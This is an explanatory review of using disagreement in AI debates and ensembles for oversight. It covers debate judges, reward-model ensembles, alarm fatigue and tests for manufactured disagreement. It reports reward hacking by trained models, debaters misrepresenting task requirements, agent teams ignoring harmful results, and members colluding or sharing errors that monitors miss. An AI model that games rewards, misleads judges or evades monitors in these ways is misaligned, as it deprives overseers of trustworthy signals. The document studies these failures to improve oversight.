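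The researchers then varied the members' personas on an eight-step scale, from the troublemaker, who puts accuracy first, to a "peacemaker", who tries to please the others even if accuracy suffers. Two Qwen members answered between 82.0% and 83.9% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, and did worst when both were peacemakers. A Qwen member and a Llama member scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best when both were troublemakers. On a harder test of academic knowledge, the choice of personas changed the score by up to 5.9 points.

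Yao and colleagues recommend mixing troublemakers and peacemakers because many of their best combinations included both. The evidence for mixing is fairly weak, and much weaker than the case against using only peacemakers. They tried 45 or 81 combinations for each pair of models and picked the best one on the same questions they used to score it, which favours lucky combinations. Even the best two-member debates on CommonsenseQA were less accurate than a single Qwen model, which scored 85.5%.

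Telling models that they will receive a payoff for each correct answer doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), this did not significantly reduce how often models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one, and in many cases they switched more often.

A member that is right when the others are wrong is especially valuable. In logic problems, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that pressure from a majority made members less likely to correct themselves. Debates seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but doing so contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. An order to object might keep a correct dissenter from giving in, but it would do the same for an incorrect one, and it would create dissenters where everyone had been right. Recording each member's answer before the discussion preserves the original disagreement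 without such an order.

### Devil's advocates in human groups

Organisations have long tried to get the benefits of dissent by asking someone to play devil's advocate. In the experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, sincere dissent worked better than all three versions of this role-play. The group knew that the advocate really held the assigned position in one version, knew that the advocate held a different position in another, and did not know the advocate's opinion in the third.

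Role-play was less effective even when people knew the advocate held the assigned view, so its weakness cannot be due only to people ignoring objections they know the speaker doesn't believe. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed.

Better arguments are also an unlikely explanation. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that made the same comparison using preprogrammed messages about how much compensation to award in a case. Two other people appeared to agree with the participant on a low sum, while a dissenter favoured a high one. The dissenter either held this view or was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, and the arguments were identical in both conditions. In an interview for Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for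 Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people rethink because they are challenged by someone who truly believes something different.

If this is right, the finding is hard to carry over to language models. Nobody has shown that a model rethinks more thoroughly when it takes an objection to be sincere. Qian's recipients could not know that their challengers were acting on orders, and they still kept their answers over 90% of the time. The psychologists measured how well people think after hearing dissent, but an overseer wants to know whether an objection is evidence of an error. A sincere dissenter who is wrong could stimulate good thinking without being a useful warning. The result might apply more directly to a person who reads a model's objections and knows that a prompt required them, but the experiment did not involve AI.

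Role-play has some value for people, too. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate opposing plans. Nemeth also spoke well of an investment firm that spends several days writing out why a decision it has already made may be wrong. She considers this close to real dissent because people have to find the weaknesses themselves. The equivalent for an AI reviewer would be an instruction to build a case against a code change, for example by trying to exploit it, before giving a verdict.

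### Why assigned opposition can still inform a judge

The best defence of assigned dissent comes from "AI safety via debate" (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge knows that the debaters would disagree whatever the truth was, so the judge learns nothing from the disagreement itself and has to rely on their arguments.

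Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, describe the judge's task with a standard rule for updating on evidence. An argument changes the odds by a factor of

probability of hearing this argument if the change is unsafe / probability of hearing it if the change is safe

Suppose a debater must always argue that a code change is unsafe. It can produce a convincing exploit for 50% of unsafe changes and can fake one for 5% of safe changes. When it presents an exploit, the odds that the change is unsafe rise tenfold. When it can offer only vague complaints, the odds are multiplied by 0.50/0.95, so they fall by almost half. The objection itself has a factor of 1 because the debater always objects, but the judge learns from whether a convincing exploit supports it.

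This works only if it is easier to argue convincingly for the truth than for a falsehood. If the debater could also fake an exploit for 50% of safe changes, the factor would be 1 and the debate would be useless. Chen and colleagues prove that competition alone cannot prevent this. Debaters gain nothing by making informative arguments to a judge who ignores them, and the judge has no reason to stop ignoring arguments that are uninformative. The proof concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with experiments in which debate helped.

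Their own experiments show that a debate with assigned sides can do much worse than a single model. Models had to find errors in GPT-4's responses on three tasks. The main score, F2, combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right, giving more weight to the errors caught. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone, but 56.4 when it judged a competitive debate between itself and Llama 3.1. A collaborative version, in which debaters had to quote checkable evidence and accept each other's correct points, scored 86.3. The three methods ranked in the same order over ten repeated runs. Debaters with assigned sides often misrepresented the task's requirements or made overconfident claims.

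The scores exaggerate how much better the collaborative version would be for a busy overseer. On the math word problems, the published figures imply that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, caught about 98% of the errors on its own, and 66% of its flags were right. After the competitive debate, it caught 64% of the errors, and 67% of its flags were right. After the collaborative debate, it caught every error, but only 64% of its flags were right. So assigning sides made the judge flag far fewer responses without making its flags much more reliable, and collaboration did little to reduce false alarms.

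The choice of judge also made a large difference. With the same two models but Llama as judge, competitive debate scored 80.2, close to either model's score alone.

### When debate helps the judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging recent result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic and another copy defend a false one. People chose the statement they believed, read the debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

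The gain is modest. Guessing between the two statements would give 50% accuracy, and the people who read debates started below that, so they had more mistaken beliefs to correct than the adviser group did. A weighted vote of several judges worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less consistently. With no assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. When similar AI judges deliberated, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The debates of Yao and colleagues showed a similar pattern, which could harm a panel's verdict even if the debate itself went well.

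People who already have access to a fairly reliable model may gain little from reading arguments for both sides. In a preliminary experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about difficult problems with two possible answers. Those who also read short arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answers. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a single round of arguments is a weak form of debate, but any such method should be compared with simply accepting the model's answers.

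The judge's ability matters in ways that are not yet clear. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to decide which answers to reward during training, and found that extra turns helped more when the judge was weak. A weakened judge with one more rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as a normal judge with a shorter debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared adversarial debate with a format in which the two models try to resolve their disagreement step by step. Resolving the disagreement worked better for the weakest judge, by 6.3% on average. Debate worked better for two stronger judges, by 3.7% and 2.8%, perhaps because they could learn from the conflict. These results are compatible, since a weak judge may gain from a longer debate but gain more when the models resolve some of the disagreement themselves.

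### Critics that are free to agree

Much of the benefit of debate may not require assigned sides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another decide whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge scored 7 to 16 points higher than with the proposer alone for three of five combinations of models, and no differently for the other two.

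Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a builder could test both conditions before using a critic.

Where the critic helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they did not reject noticeably more correct ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The critic was free to agree in this setup, so its decision to object is itself informative. Ordering it to oppose every solution would remove that information and leave judges with only its arguments.

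Asad and colleagues directly compared compulsory objections with questions. They gave groups of three models prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and measured how many answers were unsafe. In one version, a "devil" rejected each answer and an "angel" supported it, whether or not the answer was safe. In another, a questioner asked for evidence and clarification. The table covers HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

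| Method | Unsafe answers, first group of models | Unsafe answers, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Each model answers alone | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Models discuss as equals | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Devil and angel | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |

The devil and angel helped the first group but did slightly worse than ordinary discussion in the second. They also caused the most switches from safe answers to unsafe ones. That could help someone expose a model's weaknesses, but it is a serious drawback in a panel whose answers people will use. The questioner did best with both groups. It was a different model, GPT-4o-mini, which may have contributed to its results, although a weaker questioner also helped.

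Even when models are free to criticize, they can miss what matters most. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided a task among eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's.

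Requiring a reviewer to approve each part did not reliably close the gap. Results were similar whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager. Instructions to consider the safety of the whole system did not fix the problem either. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they did see harmful results, they more often ignored them or treated them as somebody else's responsibility. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one programmer responsibility for the whole system, with the authority to change any file.

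## What enforced disagreement does to an overseer's alarms

The simplest way to use an ensemble for oversight is to accept an answer when all the members agree and send it to a person when they don't. Each disagreement is then an alarm. If the members report probabilities or scores, the builder must decide how large a difference counts as disagreement, and a lower threshold produces more alarms.

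An alarm can be useful even when it doesn't make the pooled answer more accurate. If one code reviewer rightly objects to a change and the other two outvote it, the objection adds nothing to the ensemble's accuracy, and Brown and Kuncheva would count it as bad diversity. But under the alarm rule, the objection sends the change to a person who can find the problem.

### Counting flags and caught errors

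Two hypothetical ensembles give the same 1,000 pooled answers, 50 of them wrong. One has enforced diversity, meaning its training rewards disagreement. The other is a control with the same design and training budget but no such reward. The control's members disagree on 40% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. The members of the enforced-diversity ensemble disagree on 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

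| | Control ensemble | Enforced diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Right answers flagged | 28.5 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Total flags | 48.5 | 220 |
| Precision (share of flags that are errors) | 41% | 14% |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 30 of 951.5 (3.2%) | 20 of 780 (2.6%) |

(The half answers are averages over many such batches.)

Both ensembles have a pooled accuracy of 95%, but the one with enforced diversity catches ten more errors and requires the overseer to read about four and a half times as much.

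An overseer who can read only 50 answers per batch catches far fewer errors when diversity is enforced. The control ensemble's flags fit within that limit, so the overseer can read them all and catch 20 errors. The other ensemble raises 220 flags, most of them false, so reading 50 at random would catch only about 7. Reading the largest disagreements first would help if they were more likely to be errors, but a reward for disagreement can also make harmless disagreements large.

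### Extra flags must beat random review

An overseer with time to spare could also catch more errors by reading a random sample of the unflagged answers. This needs no second ensemble, so a second ensemble should do at least as well.

Suppose the second ensemble flags everything the control ensemble flags, plus some other answers. It adds 171.5 flags and catches 10 more errors, or one for about every 17 extra reviews. The control ensemble left 951.5 answers unflagged, 30 of them wrong, so random checks of those answers would find one error in about 32 reviews. At that rate, 171.5 random reviews would catch 5.4 errors, so the extra flags are better than random review in this example, though not by a wide margin.

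To get a general rule, let W be the number of wrong answers that the control ensemble leaves unflagged and R the number of right ones. The second ensemble flags a share a of the wrong ones and a share b of the right ones. Its extra flags beat random review if

aW / (aW + bR) > W / (W + R)

The left side is the share of errors among the extra flags, and the right side is the share of errors among all the answers the control ensemble left unflagged. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

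a > b

In the example, a is 10/30, or 33%, and b is 161.5/921.5, or 17.5%, so an extra flag is only about twice as likely to fall on a given wrong answer as on a given right one. The second ensemble's overall rates of 60% and 20% make it look more selective because they include flags that the control ensemble would have raised anyway.

If the training objective adds disagreement regardless of whether an answer is right, a equals b and the extra flags amount to a random sample of answers. Reviewing them would catch some errors, but reviewing the same number of answers chosen at random would catch as many, and an overseer could mistake the flags for warnings. If members disagree mostly on easy answers, the extra flags could be even worse than a random sample. Abe and colleagues found that counterfactual accuracy rises, but this does not show whether the extra flags are better than random, since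 most unflagged answers are right anyway.

The calculation changes if the two ensembles flag different answers. Suppose their flags are unrelated, except that both are more common on wrong answers. The second ensemble would then flag 60% of the 30 errors that the control ensemble missed. Reviewing the answers flagged by either ensemble would catch these 18 extra errors for about 202 more reviews, or about 11 reviews per extra error. An overseer who used only the second ensemble would miss 8 of the 20 errors that the control ensemble caught.

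Selecting training data by a real ensemble's disagreement does not always beat selecting it at random. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned several copies of one language model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. They selected 4,096 comparisons for training from a pool of almost 93,000. Choosing the comparisons on which the members disagreed most did not produce a significantly more accurate model than choosing at random.

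Choosing useful training examples is a different task from catching errors, since some errors teach a model little. But Gleave and Irving also tested more directly whether the members' disagreement tracked their error, using labels from another model whose probabilities they knew exactly. The rank correlation between the two was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model, which is a reason to make members more diverse in some way.

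### Lowering the reward when members disagree

Gleave and Irving trained reward models, which developers use to train other language models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained this way can learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. One defence is to use an ensemble of reward models and lower the score of any answer on which they disagree. The alarm then triggers an automatic penalty instead of a human review.

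*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares two rules of this kind with plain averaging. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. The table applies them to invented scores from five reward models, using 0.5 as the multiple in the second rule.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
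|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad answer that one member overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Bad answer that every member overrates | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging ranks the second answer above the first, and the two cautious rules correct this. All three rules rank the third answer highest because the members agree on it.

Coste and colleagues used five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and a much larger reward model in place of human preferences. In some runs, they also flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they picked the answer with the highest average score in those runs, results eventually got worse as the number of answers grew toward 12,500. This didn't happen with either cautious rule. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization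 but prevented it only with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

During reinforcement learning on the average score, the variance between members rose to about two and a half times its starting value. With the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. Without the penalty, training had moved the model towards answers that some members overrated, and the members' disagreement was a real sign of this.

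Nobody had pushed those members to differ. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a training term to make their five members, all LoRA versions of one base model, differ. The term rewarded the members when their added weights pointed in different directions, so it did not directly reward different scores.

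The extra term made little difference to pooled accuracy. Compared with an ordinary ensemble of the same type, it raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0% with a 7-billion-parameter base model and left it at 69.7% with a smaller one. It seems to have affected the warning signal more. In the ordinary ensemble, disagreement rose steeply early in reinforcement learning and afterwards hardly separated good answers from those of an overoptimized model. In the diverse ensemble, disagreement rose gradually as training went on.

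This is encouraging but limited evidence that enforced diversity can improve an alarm. Zhai and colleagues showed how average disagreement changed over training, but an overseer can't work out from this how many bad answers a given number of flags would catch. They compared the quality of their final language model with that of one trained using a single reward model, so the improvement may have come from using an ensemble and a penalty at all, rather than from enforced diversity. They also warn that the penalty can be too large for good answers that resemble the training data. Such a mistake is a false alarm that no person reviews, and the model learns to avoid a good answer.

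How the penalty treats disagreement matters too. According to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, averaging, taking the lowest score and subtracting the variance are all limits or approximations of one formula:

adjusted score = −k × log(average of exp(−score/k))

In the full formula, a large k gives the average score, and a k close to zero gives the lowest. The variance rule keeps only the first two terms of the formula's expansion, and multiplying the variance by 0.5 corresponds to k = 1. For the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8, the full formula gives 1.2 at k = 1, while the variance rule gives −1.5, which is lower than any member's score. The variance rule can therefore overreact to a single extreme score, and members trained to differ may produce more such scores.

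Constant offsets like those Jeffares and colleagues found would affect the two cautious rules differently. If one member always scored 3 points below the others, the variance rule would subtract the same amount from every answer on which the members otherwise agreed, so the ranking of those answers would not change. The lowest-score rule would use that member's score for almost every answer, so the ensemble would behave like a single reward model.

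Disagreement about a score can come from differences in what people want as well as from error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a penalty with separate weights for disagreement between models and disagreement between simulated human annotators. An overseer could use a similar distinction to decide whether to clarify an unclear request or check an unreliable answer. Enforced diversity makes the distinction harder to draw because it adds a third source of disagreement.

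In a small test, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found no clear benefit from penalising disagreement. They had a weak language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems and used five judges' scores to pick one answer per problem. About 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing by average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, while penalising disagreement and choosing by lowest score each gave 13. Five judges did slightly better than one. With so few correct picks, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the penalty.

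### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared reward model ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They pretrained five models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times. They used the ensembles and single reward models to pick the best of many summaries, then had a larger reward model compare each pick with a summary from the original model. The larger model rated the pick higher 90% of the time for ensembles with different pretraining, 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for single reward models.

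Even the more diverse ensembles did not stop reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five hacks that every member rewarded. A chat assistant learned to give its answers as lists. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the assistant's answers after training with the ensemble. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances of error.

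A disagreement penalty cannot prevent these hacks, because the members agree about them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for borderline cases but not for answers far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Reward training tends to push a model towards such answers.

Using models from different developers may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve maths problems using a reward based on the average judgement of itself and three other models, from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The reward did not include a penalty for disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped.

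Afrin and Shihab show why disagreement is a poor guide to errors of this kind. Suppose each of five judges makes an error with two independent parts, one that all the judges share and one of its own. Then

variance of the pooled error = shared variance + individual variance / 5

average disagreement = individual variance × 4/5

The shared part appears only in the first line. The table uses invented values to compare three groups of judges.

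| Group of judges | Shared variance | Individual variance | Pooled error variance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judges | 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Judges with independent errors | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Similar judges pushed apart | 4 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The independent judges disagree five times as much as the similar ones, and their pooled error is less than a quarter as large. Enforcing diversity on the similar judges can turn them into the third group, which disagrees as much as the independent judges but has five times their pooled error. A builder who saw only the similar and independent groups might wrongly conclude that more disagreement means less error.

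No statistic calculated from the scores alone can measure an error that all the judges share. The true quality of an answer could be one point lower, with every judge overrating it by one point more, and the scores would be the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that measuring shared error requires outside evidence or additional assumptions. For a code change, outside evidence could be the result of running the program.

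Adding members doesn't remove a shared bias either. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider reward models drawn independently from the same source, such as repeated training runs. They prove that as the ensemble grows, a language model trained on its average score approaches the one that would be trained on the source's average reward model. The result approaches the best achievable if that average is unbiased, but otherwise a larger ensemble only brings it closer to the biased result.

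Shared errors become more dangerous when an AI system can try many answers, since it needs to find only one that the judges overrate. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the upper bound on how much the judges overrate the chosen answer grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers tried, so going from 4 answers to 32 raises it by 58%.

In the worked example, 2.6% of the answers that the second ensemble's members agreed on were wrong, only slightly less than the control ensemble's 3.2%. The second ensemble's agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is because its members disagreed on more than a fifth of all answers.

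### How people respond to frequent alarms

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer recognises every error in a flagged answer. Research on other alarm systems suggests that this becomes less likely when most alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers in safety-related workplaces set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. As a result, most alarms are false, and operators trust the system less, take longer to react and respond less often, an effect known as "cry wolf".

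Hospital alarms are a close comparison for the ensemble in which 14% of flagged items were errors. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites a finding that only 10–20% of clinical alarms require intervention. It describes the greatest danger as learned inattention, in which staff assume without thinking that an alarm is unlikely to matter. Another review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, links alarm fatigue to delayed responses and to staff turning alarms down or off.

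But alarms are not always harmful. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. A queue of flagged code changes is also less disruptive than a bedside monitor that may sound hundreds of times a day. Reviewers can choose when to read the queue, so their attention may decline more slowly.

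Even a moderate decline in the share of flagged errors that reviewers recognise could cancel the benefit of the extra flags. The control ensemble flags 20 errors and the enforced one flags 30, so the enforced ensemble helps only if that share stays above two thirds of its level with the control. For example, reviewers who recognise 90% of the errors flagged by the control ensemble catch 18. To catch more with the enforced ensemble, they must recognise over 60% of the errors it flags, while reading more than four times as many answers.

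People may also struggle to use a disagreement they notice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from panels of up to five AI models on tasks such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. Disagreement within the panel could make participants rely less on the majority's advice, but did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate. When the majority is usually right, a general loss of trust in it can do as much harm as good.

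In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, displaying a disagreement did not change participants' decisions. Adding detail does not reliably help, since an earlier study cited there found that adding information about each model to a simple disagreement signal could make people rely on AI too much. These participants were making quick judgements, whereas a code reviewer can run tests to see which ensemble member is right. A disagreement flag is probably most useful if it comes with a specific claim that the reviewer can check.

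### When a missed error justifies many false alarms

Whether an overseer should accept the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the time a review takes. The figures in the table are based on a 15-minute review and a reviewer who recognises every error.

| What the overseer reads | Reviews per error caught | Reading time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| The control ensemble's flags | 2.4 | 36 minutes |
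| The extra flags from enforced diversity | 17 | 4.3 hours |
| A random sample of what the control ensemble left unflagged | 32 | 7.9 hours |

If a missed error does less harm than losing 4.3 hours of a reviewer's time, the extra flags are not worth reading. This might be true of a misaligned button or a badly worded message. If the harm is equivalent to losing between 4.3 and 7.9 hours, the extra flags are worth reading, but random checks are not worth doing.

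If a missed flaw would take more than 7.9 hours to deal with, even random checks save more time than they use. A security flaw that exposes customer records could easily take hundreds of hours, so in principle someone should read every change. When there isn't enough time for that, the flags are still useful for deciding what to read first. An overseer should check the control ensemble's flags before the extra ones, which is possible only if the two sets are kept separate.

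These limits depend strongly on how common errors are. If only 5 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the flagging rates stayed the same, finding each extra error would take about 170 reviews, and random checks would find one error in about every 323 answers. The same ensemble could therefore be worth using for a weak AI system but a waste of time for a strong one, unless the strong system's rare errors are also much more harmful.

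Inattention also increases the number of reviews needed to catch each error. If reviewers skim the extra flags and recognise only half of the errors among them, they catch about one error in every 34 reviews. They would then do slightly better to ignore the extra flags and read a random sample carefully.

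## How to test whether an ensemble's disagreement is real

Before anyone relies on an ensemble's alarms, its builder can find out how much of the disagreement comes from the training objective. The procedure has seven steps, starting with the sources of disagreement that are easiest to check, because they would otherwise distort the later measurements.

A hypothetical company uses three code reviewers, A, B and C, all small models fine-tuned from the same base. Each outputs a probability that a code change is unsafe, and the company averages the three. Training used squared loss with a reward for diversity. If the highest and lowest probabilities differ by more than 0.4, a person reviews the change. The company kept 1,000 past changes out of training, and experts have determined that 200 of them were unsafe.

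### A control ensemble and two losses

The first step is to train a control ensemble from the same base model and data, with the same amount of tuning but no reward for diversity. Ideally, the control is trained several times, since a chance result from a single run could look like an effect of the reward. Disagreement that appears only in the rewarded ensemble may be manufactured. If both ensembles show the same disagreement, the reward did not cause it, but it may still be noise from the random seeds.

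The second step compares the diversity that the reward added with the member loss that it added. On the 1,000 past changes, the company finds:

| Ensemble | Average member loss | DIV | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.088 |
| Rewarded for diversity | 0.136 | 0.052 | 0.084 |
| Rewarded, constant offsets removed | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.084 |

The reward increased diversity by 0.040 and member loss by 0.036, so 90% of the new disagreement only offsets the reviewers' larger errors. If that share were 100% or more, the reward would not have improved the pooled answer, and most of the added disagreement would probably be manufactured.

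Neither result is conclusive. A clear improvement in pooled loss could come from changes that nobody worries about, so it doesn't prove that the alarms work. A reviewer that has learned a harder rival rule may itself have a high loss, as the networks that learned to recognise vehicles did.

### Offsets and dropped members

The last row of the table comes from the third step, which subtracts each reviewer's constant offset. Reviewers A and B report 0.10 on average and C reports 0.40, so their offsets from the ensemble's average of 0.20 are −0.10, −0.10 and +0.20. Subtracting these offsets lowers DIV by the average of their squares, 0.020, which is half of what the reward had added. The control has almost no offsets to remove.

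C's output is normally 0.3 higher than the other two, so a further gap of only 0.1 raises a flag. Removing the offsets reduces the number of flagged changes from 300 to 160 out of 1,000. The corrected numbers are no longer probabilities, but the flags depend only on the gaps between them.

An ensemble can pass this test and still contain collusion that varies from one input to the next, as Jeffares and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose A's output is 0.2 too high on changes submitted in the morning and 0.2 too low in the afternoon, while B's errors are the reverse. Both have an average offset of zero, so there is nothing to subtract. A builder who suspects such a pattern can calculate offsets separately for each time of day, programming language or team, but with very small groups the subtraction also removes real disagreement.

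The fourth step is to drop members at random and see how much worse the pooled answer gets. With squared loss and plain averaging, the result follows from a standard formula for random samples. If K of M members remain, then on average over all possible choices

pooled loss of K members = pooled loss of M members + DIV × (M − K) / (K(M − 1))

Dropping one of three reviewers therefore adds a quarter of DIV. The rewarded ensemble's loss rises from 0.084 to 0.097, while the control's rises from 0.088 to 0.091, so losing one reviewer eliminates the reward's small advantage. Even with the offsets removed, the rewarded ensemble's loss rises to 0.092.

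The formula also shows that the test can establish little in this setting, because the rise depends only on DIV, whatever caused it. Two members with complementary knowledge would also do worse apart, while an ensemble of identical members would pass perfectly. Random dropping does show whether the individual reports are safe to read alone, and it provides separate information when an ensemble votes or uses another loss.

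Dropping one member can also show whether the others depend on it. The company's average report is 0.20, and 20% of the changes are unsafe. Without C, the average falls to 0.10, because A and B have come to rely on C's exaggerated reports to raise it.

### How much disagreement familiar data allow

The fifth step is to measure disagreement on familiar data that the members have not seen. After removing the offsets, the company's ensemble flags 16% of the past changes and 22% of 500 changes from this month. Because the rate is already 16% on ordinary past code, most of the 22% does not suggest a problem with this month's code. When an ensemble disagrees about as often on familiar inputs as on new ones, and the control is usually right on the familiar ones, the objective is the most likely cause.

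One way to test whether an ensemble's disagreement is real is to train some new models to disagree on a batch of recent inputs and others to disagree on an equally large batch of familiar ones, with the same pressure to disagree, then compare how much the models in each group disagree. Disagreement should be easier on unfamiliar inputs, where several rules may fit the training labels equally well, than on familiar inputs, where similar training examples limit what a model can answer without losing accuracy.

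Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) turned this idea into a statistical test, called the Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for any given input the same. The test starts from a classifier already in use and works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier to give the correct labels on the original training data and to contradict the existing classifier on a small batch of unlabelled inputs.
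2. Train up to four more, each on the inputs in the batch that no earlier one has contradicted.
3. Record the share of the batch that at least one new classifier contradicted.
4. Repeat all of this 100 times on equally large batches of held-out familiar inputs.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is higher than in 95% of the familiar runs.

The last step sets the false alarm rate at about 5%. To keep the new classifiers accurate, the training objective gives contradicting one input in a batch of N only 1/(N + 1) of the weight of fitting one training example. Contradicting all the inputs in a batch of 50 therefore counts slightly less (50/51) than fitting one training example. Training also stops if accuracy on familiar validation data falls by more than 5%.

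The company runs this test with one control reviewer as the existing classifier. In 95 of 100 runs on batches of 50 past changes, the new reviewers contradict it on at most 18 changes. They contradict it on 27 of 50 changes from this month, so the archive evidently restricts the verdict less on the new changes than on the old ones. If they had contradicted it on only 17, the company could not have drawn that conclusion, because the same pressure could have produced that number on familiar code.

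### Deliberate disagreement as a detector

Ginsberg and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary ensemble, using disagreement as the signal for both. The table gives the share of changed batches each detected at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Data | Inputs in the batch | Ordinary ensemble | Trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from a newer collection | 10 | 23% | 37% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% |
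| Tissue images from another hospital | 10 | 10% | 97% |
| | 50 | 13% | 96% |
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 10 | 2% | 24% |
| | 50 | 32% | 82% |

The result is most impressive on the tissue images, where ordinary members hardly reacted to the new hospital, while members trained to disagree nearly always needed only ten images to detect the change. The heart disease comparison is less controlled, since the method used decision trees and the ordinary ensemble used neural networks. With 50 patients, a simpler test that trains a classifier to tell old data from new detected 98% of the changes, more than the 82% in the table.

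On the photographs, disagreement also helped identify the existing classifier's errors. As more classifiers joined, its accuracy rose on the inputs where none of them had contradicted it, so the first inputs to draw disagreement were often ones it had got wrong.

The test works only if training stops early enough. With too much training, the new classifiers contradicted the existing one on every input, familiar or not, and the difference that the test relies on disappeared. For batches of 100 photographs, this difference was largest after about 50 training steps.

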